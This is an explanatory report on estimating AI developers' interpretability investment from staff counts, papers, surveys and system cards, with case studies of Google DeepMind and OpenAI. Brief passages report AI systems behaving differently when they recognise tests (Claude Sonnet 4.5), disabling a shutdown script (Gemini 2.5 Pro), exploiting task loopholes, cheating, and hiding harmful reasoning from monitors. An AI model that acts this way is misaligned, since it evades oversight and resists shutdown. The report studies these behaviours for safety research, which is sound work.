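# Measuring interpretability investment across AI developers by headcount, papers and releases

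## What interpretability investment is and why outsiders must estimate it

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computations, not only its inputs and outputs. Several of the companies that build the most capable models employ teams to do it. A company's interpretability investment is the staff time, computing power and money it gives to this work, whether or not it publishes the results. Almost no developer discloses these figures, so outsiders have to use public indicators, such as the number of papers, to estimate whether a company's investment rose, stalled or shrank between 2022 and 2026. These indicators tend to rise and fall with investment, but they can also change when investment doesn't.

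### What interpretability researchers look for

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers until the model does its task well, and no engineer decides what any one of those numbers is for. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei compares this to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions but doesn't decide the exact structure. Amodei has a stake in the subject as chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, but few people in the field would dispute the comparison. *Mechanistic interpretability*, the most ambitious branch of interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the specific computations a network has learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of that branch, presents interpretability as a step beyond measuring how well a model performs.

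Interpretability research naturally starts with the single neuron, one of the small units whose activity makes up the model's internal state. Researchers who studied image models between 2014 and 2020 found neurons that detect cars, and they could trace how a car neuron draws on detectors for wheels lower in the picture. In language models, Amodei recounts, Anthropic's researchers found a few readable neurons and a great many that responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. The cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

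A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to undo that mixture by rewriting a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers record the activity at one place in the model while it processes a lot of text, then train the autoencoder to reproduce each recording, with a penalty for using many features at once. This penalty leads many of the features to correspond to something a person can recognise. The full set of features for one place in one model is called a dictionary.

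The best-known feature Anthropic has found in a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Its researchers identified the direction in the model's activity that corresponded to the bridge, strongly amplified it, and put the altered model online for a few days. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from late 2024, Amodei says a user could ask the model how its day had been and get an answer about feeling expansive like the arches of the bridge. The demonstration was half a joke, but it also showed that changing the feature changed the model's behaviour. That is much better evidence that the model uses the feature than a correlation with bridge-related text, and a list of features can't provide it.

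Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. If he's right, Anthropic's dictionary of features covered about 3 percent of the total at best. This kind of work has no obvious end point, so there is no obvious limit on what a company could spend on it.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect one property, such as deception. The researcher picks the property beforehand, collects examples with and without it, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this concept-first approach from reverse engineering, where the researcher starts from the network's parts and tries to work out what they do. The two approaches also differ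 in how much investment they require. One person with modest hardware can train a useful probe, while building a dictionary of millions of features for a large model takes a team and a good deal of computing power.

### Inputs, outputs and use

People who disagree about whether a company "invests in interpretability" are often talking about different quantities. Some mean inputs (researchers, computing power and money), some mean outputs (the papers and tools the company releases), and others mean use (whether anyone runs interpretability tests on a model before the company sells it). The public evidence for use is mostly in system cards, which some developers call model cards. Developers publish these documents with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

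Strictly, investment means the inputs. Outsiders can see only the outputs and use, which are a less reliable guide to inputs than one might expect.

Counting only papers can make a growing interpretability effort look like a shrinking one. For example, an invented company, Alder, has ten interpretability researchers in 2024. They publish eight papers, and the company's system cards contain no interpretability tests. In 2025 Alder hires ten more researchers and asks most of the team to build tools for checking its next flagship model. The team publishes only four papers that year, but the next system card describes two tests that used the model's internals.

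Another invented company, Birch, cuts its team from twelve people to six in January 2025. Papers take months to write and release, so work the departing researchers had nearly finished keeps appearing all year, and Birch publishes nine papers, up from six. Its count will eventually fall, perhaps in 2026, but until then the same observer would call Birch the company investing more.

Real companies show the same gaps. Amodei writes that Anthropic invests in interpretability startups, an input that may never produce a paper with Anthropic's name on it. Anthropic also says on its interpretability team's web page that the team's early work mapped the internal mechanisms of models, and that the team now increasingly applies its methods to explain the behaviour of real models. Such a shift can change the number and kind of papers a team writes even if its budget stays the same.

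Some uses of interpretability are hard to classify. Amodei describes an exercise in which one group at Anthropic deliberately planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other groups tried to work out what was wrong. Multiple groups succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This rehearsal showed that the tools can help find a known kind of fault, but it could not have delayed a release.

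### What "rose", "stalled" and "shrank" can mean

Even if staff figures were public, our assessment of a company's investment would still depend on what we compared them with. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person working full time or several part-time people who add up to one. An interpretability team can grow or shrink in absolute size, as a share of the whole company, or as a share of the company's safety work. These measures move in opposite directions in the figures below, which are for another invented company.

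| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability staff (FTE) | 10 | 30 |
| All safety staff (FTE) | 40 | 200 |
| Whole company (FTE) | 200 | 3,000 |
| Interpretability as a share of safety staff | 25% | 15% |
| Interpretability as a share of the company | 5% | 1% |

A team's share of its company falls whenever the company grows by a larger factor than the team. Here the team tripled while the company grew fifteenfold, so the team's share dropped to a fifth of what it had been. The company could truthfully announce that it had tripled its interpretability staff, even though interpretability had become a much smaller part of what it does. AI developers have hired quickly since 2022, so this combination of a growing team and a shrinking share should be common.

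The absolute size of an interpretability team is the better guide to how much research gets done, since thirty people can study more than ten, however many salespeople the company employs. The team's share of the company's staff is a better, though loose, indicator of priorities, because opening a sales office lowers it even if nobody has reconsidered the research. Its share of safety staff shows whether the company favors interpretability over other ways of making models safe. That share can also rise for a bad reason. If a company dismissed half its safety staff but kept the whole interpretability team, the team's share would double without any new researchers.

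"Stalled" is the hardest of the three words to define. In absolute terms, it means a team has stayed about the same size, within the large error of an outsider's estimate. But Amodei describes interpretability as being in a race with the growing abilities of models. On that view, a team of constant size is falling behind, because the models it has to explain keep getting bigger. Someone who doesn't accept that view can reasonably call the same team steady.

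### Where the companies stood in 2022

A comparison that starts in 2022 mainly covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some later entrants, such as xAI, did not exist then, so they have no baseline for that year.

Much of the early work on interpretability involved Chris Olah, whom Amodei credits as one of the first to attempt a systematic programme for understanding the inner workings of neural networks. Olah did this work at Google and then at OpenAI. At the end of 2020 he, Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, where they made interpretability central to the company's direction and focused it on language models.

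Anthropic's investment in interpretability was already high when the period began. In an August 2022 survey of technical work on AI alignment, the outside researchers Thomas and Eli listed interpretability first in their short summary of what Anthropic was doing. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in early 2025, Amodei said that the company had kept an interpretability team throughout, although the work had no commercial value for about four years.

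OpenAI had lost the leader of its interpretability research, and most of that research stopped after the split. The clearest evidence of its position comes from the company. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published that August, concedes that its plan gave too little weight to robustness and interpretability, two areas that OpenAI was "currently underinvested in", and invites researchers to apply. Companies rarely volunteer that they spend too little on something. The statement has no figures in it, but it fixes the direction of the baseline better than any outsider's guess could. Low did not mean zero, however. In November 2022 Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) summarised discussions among researchers from several organisations, and OpenAI was one of them. (Conjecture was a startup with an interpretability team of its own.)

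Interpretability investment is harder to estimate for DeepMind, which merged with Google's Brain team in 2023 to become Google DeepMind. Thomas and Eli's summary of its alignment work includes debate between AI systems and the study of possible threats, but not interpretability. They warned that the length of their entries reflected how much they knew, so the omission is weak evidence. Conjecture did include DeepMind researchers in its discussions. In February 2023, the podcast AXRP (2023) introduced Neel Nanda as about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team, so the team existed or was at least forming by then. Its size in 2022 is unclear from these sources.

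Neither Thomas and Eli's survey nor Conjecture's list of organisations includes Meta. Both came out of a fairly small community concerned with the risks of advanced AI, which could easily have missed a Meta researcher who published on neural network internals at academic conferences. Meta's interpretability investment in 2022 is therefore unknown, though probably small.

A good part of the field was also outside these companies. Thomas and Eli list interpretability work at Conjecture and at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, so the field could grow quickly without any large developer spending more. Researchers also moved between companies. Nanda had worked with Olah at Anthropic before he went to DeepMind. Jeffrey Wu, one of the three people who signed OpenAI's 2022 statement, appears among the Anthropic researchers in the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues. When a researcher changes employer,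 one company's count rises and another's falls while the total effort stays the same.

### Whether other developers followed Anthropic

These starting positions bear on Anthropic's claim about its own influence. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company sets an example on safety and its competitors copy it. Fortune (2025) reported that he contrasted this with a race to the bottom, in which companies release products as fast as they can without minding the risks. Interpretability is one of his favourite examples. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that Anthropic worked on it in public for years, that job candidates came to Anthropic because of it, and that he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why. He said interpretability teams appeared elsewhere soon afterwards.

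If that is right, it is an argument for safety-minded companies to compete at the frontier, since their example changes what the others do. Amodei is not a neutral source, though. At the CFR event he brought up interpretability after the host suggested that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing. He also told Fridman that some competitors were inspired by Anthropic's example, while others worried about looking less responsible. A company with the second motive has reason to publish visible papers but little reason to fund much research behind them, and counting papers alone would not distinguish it from a company that was inspired. In 2025 Amodei was still urging Google DeepMind and OpenAI to give the field more resources, which suggests he thought they had only partly followed Anthropic's example.

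A rise in investment at OpenAI or Google DeepMind after 2022 would be consistent with his claim but wouldn't prove it. Olah did interpretability research at Google and OpenAI before Anthropic existed, and better methods might have drawn companies in anyway. If the other developers' investment stayed flat or fell, that would weaken the claim more than a rise would support it, because there would be little sign that they had followed.

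An outsider estimating a developer's investment first has to decide which work counts as interpretability, since a broader definition raises every later number. The next step is to count staff, the closest visible measure of the investment. Papers are easier to count but reflect spending less directly, and the raw totals need correcting for gaps in the databases, for papers with authors from several institutions, and for chance. Released tools and dictionaries give some hint of the computing power used, which staff lists and paper counts capture poorly. System cards show whether anyone applies the research to models being prepared for release.

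This section discusses secrecy last because it can invalidate all the preceding points. Amodei told the CFR audience that Anthropic had published all its interpretability work, but in his 2025 essay he wrote that the company would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. A company that gains such an advantage has a reason to spend more on interpretability while publishing less of it.

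## Deciding which work counts as interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and moved on to other problems during 2025. An observer who counts only attempts to reverse-engineer models would conclude that the company's interpretability work shrank, but one who also counts studies of the reasoning text that models write could conclude from the same publications that it grew.

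Researchers don't share a definition of interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on the history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", describes four uses of it. The strictest technical use requires a claim about what causes a model's behaviour, while a looser one covers any exploration of a model's internals. The other two are cultural and refer to a movement of researchers more than to a method. The cultural uses are unsuitable for measuring investment because people who belong to the movement can change what they work on and keep the label.

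### Narrow, middle and broad definitions

The three definitions below are nested, so anything that counts under the narrow one also counts under the other two.

Under the narrow definition, work counts if its main aim is to break a model's internal activity or computations into parts, such as features or circuits, and explain what those parts do. A circuit is a small set of connected components that carries out one task. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a borderline case. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team argues that SAEs reproduce a model's activity with too much error to count as reverse-engineering, and that they show what a model represents but not how it computes. It still makes sense to include them, because researchers built them as a step towards reverse-engineering and a narrow count without them would miss most of this team's work in 2024.

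The middle definition adds work that uses a model's internals without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. This includes probes and steering, in which researchers add or subtract a direction in the model's activations while it runs. It also includes training-data attribution, which traces a behaviour back to the training examples that contributed to it, and white-box audits, safety tests that use access to the internals. Work counts if the researchers could not have done it with the model's inputs and outputs alone. Ordinary training is excluded even though it changes the internals, because its purpose isn't to find or control anything in particular inside the model.

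Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a borderline case for the middle definition. The model's rate of misbehaviour in existing alignment tests fell to 0 percent, but mainly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted an internal direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Google DeepMind's team classifies this as using internals for control, not understanding. The tests still fit the middle definition because they required access to the internals and their purpose was to learn how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

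The broad definition counts any work that helps people find out why a model behaved as it did, whatever evidence they use, even if they don't look inside the model. It includes chain-of-thought monitoring, or reading the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. It also includes explainable AI, an older field that tries to give reasons for individual predictions, for example by showing which words in the input mattered most.

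*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) is a borderline case. It proposes measuring whether a human could use a model's reasoning text to spot a dangerous action, and separates this from whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. The work narrowly qualifies as interpretability because people need to be able to read a model's reasoning to learn from it. A filter that scans the same text to block harmful requests in a finished product does not qualify, because nobody uses it to study the model.

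The definition that opened the first section is closest to the middle one.

### How Google DeepMind's team changed direction

The team's change began with doubts about whether SAEs were useful. Its researchers had been improving how accurately SAEs reproduced a model's activity, but they could not say what greater accuracy would let anyone do. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a test of SAEs on the practical task of detecting prompts where the user wants something harmful. Some of the prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying.

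They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data. An ordinary linear probe uses the model's whole activity at one layer, so it seemed more likely to learn patterns that would not hold on new prompts.

The experiment used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models. The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and checked them on 1,014 similar ones. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. To make the task harder, they included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

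The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on similar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. This score is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The SAE classifiers did worse. One that used a single feature failed to fit even the training prompts. One with about twenty features handled the training prompts and similar ones but did worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had expected it to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

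The team also checked whether SAEs were losing information by comparing linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity with probes trained on the original activity. The probes trained on the reconstruction scored about 0.002 lower on similar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 lower with the SAEs trained further on chat data. The reconstruction was evidently missing some of the information the probes needed.

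SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. A feature that responded to question marks separated the two groups of training prompts well, because only the harmless group contained questions. The researchers fixed this flaw, which presumably helped the linear probe as well, so the comparison is a little unfair to SAEs.

Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but did not think the results alone justified a change of direction. Other studies had also found problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) matched several apparent advantages of SAEs with simpler methods. Two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the Google DeepMind report, so it is not fully independent evidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known features,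 and three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features.

The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority "for the moment" and keep SAEs as one tool among several. It planned instead to compare models with each other and to study two kinds of model: those that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and those that reason in text before answering.

By the end of 2025 the team had also changed its overall goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives up on complete reverse-engineering and proposes that the team work on any problem on the path to safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) where its skills can help. The team measures progress with proxy tasks, concrete tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. It also advises researchers to try the simplest method first, even if that method ignores the model's internals.

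The team's study of shutdown resistance followed this advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a set of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. They ended the investigation without examining the model's internals.

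The team says its new approach is something broader than mechanistic interpretability. It used to pursue only work that both used a model's internals and aimed at understanding, but it now accepts work that does either.

### Less investment or the same people on other work

The team describes the change as the same researchers applying their skills to different problems. It denies that it was trying to prove itself useful to Google, and says the company gives it a lot of autonomy. It answers "Maybe?" to the objection that it is giving up, and concedes that it has abandoned complete reverse-engineering, though not the goal of making AGI go well. Nanda is blunter in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He says he didn't learn much from the first half of 2024, when the team was chasing better SAE scores, and learned far more once it asked what SAEs could do.

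This account is a credible explanation of why the work changed. The team published the negative results months before it announced the new goal, and those results cast doubt on its own earlier research. But the account doesn't show how much Google DeepMind was investing, because it includes no staff numbers or computing budget.

The team's use of computing power could have risen or fallen even if nobody left. Smith and colleagues report that training SAEs takes a lot of compute upfront and that linear probes need little, so dropping SAE research may have freed a good deal. But the team now works more with Google's largest models, where experiments need more compute. The public evidence supports a fall in narrow investment, because researchers' time moved away from reverse-engineering, but it doesn't show that the team was cut.

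Some critics think the change was a loss even if the budget stayed the same. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers have to beat simpler methods on a metric, only work that improves the metric survives, whether or not it produces understanding. The team accepts that undirected research sometimes leads to breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team expects too many researchers to favour such research because they enjoy it.

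One reader commented on the team's post, "Most people pivot quietly." If another company's team made the same change without announcing it, its narrow count would fall, and outsiders could not distinguish the change from layoffs using that count alone.

### OpenAI's work on reasoning text and sparse circuits

In late 2025, OpenAI published a large study of chain-of-thought monitoring and a new approach to reverse-engineering neural networks within five weeks of each other. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) defines interpretability as methods for understanding why a model produced a given output, and includes "chain of thought interpretability" in that category. OpenAI considers reading the reasoning text immediately useful but brittle. It considers mechanistic interpretability less useful so far, but thinks it could eventually give a more complete explanation.

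The sparse-circuits research clearly meets the narrow definition. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights, the numbers that set the strength of connections, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept across many neurons.

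The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, and for each one removed as much of the model as they could without ruining its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The one for closing quotations had 12 components and 9 connections. Deleting a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, while disabling everything else preserved it, which is strong evidence that the researchers had found the parts responsible.

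This method is still far from explaining a commercial model. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, spending roughly one researcher-day on each. They say models built this way are very inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also haven't managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

OpenAI's monitoring work covers much larger models. For *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company built 13 evaluations across 24 environments to test whether a monitor can predict aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. In almost every setting, monitors that read the model's reasoning were substantially more effective than those that saw only its actions and final answers. OpenAI later released much of the test material and added results to the system cards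 of several models, from o3 to GPT-5.4.

OpenAI calls this monitoring complementary to mechanistic interpretability, not a replacement for it. That may be its sincere research strategy, but a company could say the same while moving most of its staff to monitoring. Whether monitoring counts as interpretability makes a large difference to the number of authors counted. The sparse-circuits paper has 6 authors and *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al.) has 12, with Bowen Baker on both. A count that excludes monitoring would give 6 people, and one that includes it would give 17. Neither number estimates full-time staff, since people can sign a paper after contributing a few weeks of work.

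### Whether reading a model's reasoning counts

The best argument for counting research on chain of thought as interpretability is that the reasoning text is part of the model's computation. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain that a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes information through its layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as text and reads it again. A long enough chain of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text.

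Another reason is that developers who reward a reasoning model only for its final answer shape its reasoning text indirectly, much as they shape its internal activity. The text can then contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat.

Researchers can also experiment on the text. In its companion post on research directions, Google DeepMind's team compares the sentences of a chain of thought to the intermediate states inside a model. Researchers can measure how much a sentence matters by rerunning the reasoning 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, then comparing how often the model gets the right answer. This follows the same logic as amplifying a feature and watching the behaviour change. If two methods answer the same question, it can seem arbitrary to reject one because of where it gets its evidence. *EIS II* makes roughly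 this argument against restricting interpretability to mechanisms.

One argument against counting chain-of-thought monitoring as interpretability is that, as Korbak and colleagues concede, a model may do harmful reasoning in its internal activity while writing something innocent. Reading the text can't reveal that, and detecting it is one of the main reasons to study internals. Developers could also lose the text as evidence if they trained models to make their reasoning look good, or adopted designs that reason in numbers instead of words. Korbak and colleagues also suggest using white-box methods to check whether monitors focus on the right parts of the text, which is useful only because the two methods provide different evidence.

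Counting reasoning-text research would also distort trends in investment, which is the decisive objection here. Models trained to reason at length arrived in 2024. Researchers had studied prompted reasoning before then, but a company could hardly have had a large programme for monitoring reasoning models in 2022. Including this work would almost guarantee a rising trend at any company that later built such models, even if it cut the staff who study internals. Reasoning-text research should therefore have its own line in the results, outside the narrow and middle counts.

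### Eleven Google DeepMind outputs under each definition

The table classifies eleven outputs from January 2024 to the start of December 2025 that members of Google DeepMind's team wrote, co-wrote or supervised. Most come from the team's own posts about its change of direction, so the table is an illustration, not a full count.

| Output | Year | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, a design for SAEs | 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
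| Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs | 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Features that mark whether a model knows about an entity | 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A single direction that controls refusals | 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| SAE probes against simpler methods (Kantamneni and colleagues) | 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative results for SAEs (Smith and colleagues) | 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison of models before and after reasoning training | 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
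| Position paper on detecting deception | 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown resistance in Gemini | 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| Thought anchors, on which sentences of a model's reasoning matter | 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| Thought branches, on resampling a model's reasoning | 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| **Total for 2024** | | **3** | **4** | **4** |
| **Total for 2025** | | **2** | **4** | **7** |

The change in interpretability work from 2024 to 2025 depends on the definition. The narrow count fell from three to two, the middle count stayed at four, and the broad count rose from four to seven.

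The narrow count also understates the change. Both of its 2025 entries test whether SAEs are useful, and the team used one of them to explain why it was cutting back on SAE research. If the rule included only attempts to advance reverse-engineering, the narrow count for 2025 would be zero. The counts are also so small that a single item can change the trend. One more SAE release in 2025 would have kept the narrow count level, and leaving out the position paper would make the middle count fall.

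### Fixing the definition before counting

Anyone estimating a company's investment should report the narrow and middle counts side by side. If the narrow count falls while the middle one holds steady, the company has probably moved people from reverse-engineering to applied work on internals. If both fall, the company may have cut its investment, but it may instead be publishing less or have moved staff to research on reasoning text. The separate line for reasoning-text research helps check that last possibility.

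The definition of interpretability work has to be fixed before anyone looks at a list of publications. Otherwise, an observer who suspects that Google DeepMind retreated could find good reasons to exclude the deception paper, and one who admires the team could find equally good reasons to include the thought anchors paper. The safest approach is to write down the inclusion rules and decisions on borderline cases first, then apply them to every company and year. Two people should classify the same sample separately to see how often they disagree, since even a clear rule leaves some errors to correct.

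Analysts should classify each piece of work by what the researchers did, not by the team's name or someone else's category. Google DeepMind's team says it doesn't much care whether it is still called the "Mechanistic Interpretability Team", and that name doesn't reflect how its work has changed. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an outside survey of the field, lists "pragmatic interpretability" as a separate category, so a count of only the survey's reverse-engineering categories would leave out much of what the team now does.

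## Estimating team sizes and their share of the company

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 full-time technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. These estimates cover all technical safety staff, including people who test models for dangerous abilities or work out how to supervise them, not just interpretability teams.

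Headcount is still the closest visible indicator of investment, but an outsider needs a figure for the right group of people and a comparable figure for a second date, both of which are hard to get.

### Which sources deserve most trust

A dated statement from someone who runs an interpretability team is the best evidence an outsider can hope for, since that person knows who is on it. The headcount still needs a definition of who is included, because a lead who mentions "about twenty people" on a podcast may be counting visiting students or candidates who haven't started yet. A lead who is recruiting also has a reason to round up.

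Companies' survey answers rank slightly lower. Every company gets the same question at about the same time, which makes the answers easier to compare. But whoever fills in the form may not work on the interpretability team, and a company can decline to answer.

Author lists are the best source that doesn't depend on a company's cooperation. They are dated and anyone can check them, though being listed on a paper is only loosely related to having a job on the team. Staff profiles on LinkedIn and company websites are less reliable, because many researchers at AI companies have the title "member of technical staff" whatever they work on, and people who change teams don't always update their profiles. Howie Lempel, who compiled public information on people leaving OpenAI, cautioned that LinkedIn often gives an inaccurate picture of what someone contributed. He added that he had recorded departures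 but not new hires. Other observers probably have the same bias, because a resignation can make the news and ordinary hiring rarely does.

Job advertisements show which roles a company wants to fill, which may not reflect the size of its current team. An advertisement for an interpretability researcher could mean that the team is growing or that someone has just left. A company can also hire five people through one advertisement, or nobody. At most, a current advertisement is evidence that the company hasn't closed the team.

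Outsiders' guesses are the last source to rely on, since they are usually no better than the profiles, papers and job advertisements behind them, and they lose their caveats as people repeat them. One wiki lists 50 people for Anthropic's interpretability team, with a note that the figure has no published source. The number isn't absurd, and it may have come from somebody who knew, but without a date or a definition of who was counted, it can't be used as the start or end of a trend. An article that cited the wiki would make the number look better supported than it is.

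### What the companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers on safety and sends them a survey. In one question, it asks each company to name its technical safety teams, describe their work and give the approximate number of full-time equivalent (FTE) technical staff on each. It tells companies to count each person only once, on their primary team, and gives mechanistic interpretability as an example of technical safety research. If the companies answered in full, their responses would come close to showing how large each interpretability team is.

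Few companies answered the survey at first. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025), OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI responded in July 2025, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not. In the answers published in the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), xAI reported three people on a team that combined long-term research with product safety, and one more person on product safety alone. Zhipu called the matter confidential. OpenAI wrote that it had multiple teams working on safety, alignment and related subjects, but gave no sizes and didn't mention interpretability.

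By December 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also responding to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In it, OpenAI listed seven "subteams and projects", including one for mechanistic interpretability and another for interpreting chains of thought. Anthropic named interpretability among its safety teams. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave team sizes.

OpenAI probably gave a more detailed answer in December than in July, rather than starting an interpretability team in between, since its researchers had already joined discussions of mechanistic interpretability in 2022. It is also unclear from OpenAI's wording whether mechanistic interpretability is a standing team or a project that a few people work on.

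The answers were no more informative in July 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI repeated its list and added its Preparedness group, again without giving team sizes. Anthropic named the same teams as before and linked to their web pages. Meta, responding for the first time, named a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment and another for AI security. Neither team has interpretability in its name, but any Meta researchers who study model internals could work on either team or elsewhere in the company.

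Google DeepMind responded to both of the later surveys, but its entry for this question appears to be blank in each. It may have skipped the question, or the Institute may have lost the answer while preparing the table. The second explanation is plausible because, on the same page of the 2026 edition, OpenAI's answer to a different question is word for word the same as Google DeepMind's and refers to 3.1 Pro, a Google model. Anyone relying on a single entry should check it with the company.

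Over three surveys in a year, the number of large developers responding rose, but none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave the size of any of its safety teams.

### Outsiders' counts of safety staff

McAleese estimated the size of each organisation's team by looking at its team page, LinkedIn, its research and the people associated with that research, and then making what he called an "intuitive guess". For the large companies, he also used their published research agendas. He counted teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, such as Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and acknowledged that he could be missing many people who work on safety only some of the time.

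McAleese assigned each organisation to a single category. He put all 40 of Anthropic's people under interpretability, OpenAI and Meta under language-model safety, and Google DeepMind under miscellaneous research. The interpretability category adds up to 122 people at ten organisations, a third of them at Anthropic. As a count of interpretability researchers, that total wrongly includes Anthropic's safety researchers who don't study internals and leaves out every interpretability researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

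The company figures are probably too low. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, a third more than the estimate. Another was surprised by how small the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were. A third noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones, and suggested that he might currently be undercounting the field by 50 to 100 percent. McAleese replied that he had added organisations to the list and changed his model. Nobody has shown that the same correction applies to Anthropic alone, but if it did, the estimate of 40 would become 60 to 80.

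Six months later, Parmy Olson (2026) published a much larger count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column about how small the companies' safety staff looked beside the rest of their business. The companies had declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the text of the column in Mint, reports an estimate of 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai attributed 119 of the 373 to Anthropic, which leaves 254 for the other three.

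Glass.ai used software to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and it deliberately counted broadly. The 373 people include those who protect users' mental health or keep systems secure, some of whom have generic job titles. They also include fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, who are paid for reporting flaws. The count doesn't list interpretability staff separately.

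OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety work is spread across its main teams. This may well be true, but it is hard to test, and a company that regards most of its staff as working on safety can report almost any number.

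The surveys and the September 2025 estimate in the table count technical safety staff, while Glass.ai used its broader definition. The table does not give the size of any interpretability team.

| Company | Survey, July 2025 | Outside estimate, September 2025 | Survey, December 2025 | Glass.ai, March 2026 | Survey, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No response | 40 | No sizes given | 119 | No sizes given |
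| Google DeepMind | No response | 30 | Blank | Part of 254 | Blank |
| OpenAI | No sizes given | 15 | No sizes given | Part of 254 | No sizes given |
| Meta | No response | 5 | No response | Not covered | No sizes given |
| xAI | 3 + 1 | Not listed | Blank | Part of 254 | No response |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Confidential | Not listed | 20–30 | Not covered | 10+ |

### Why these numbers don't show a trend

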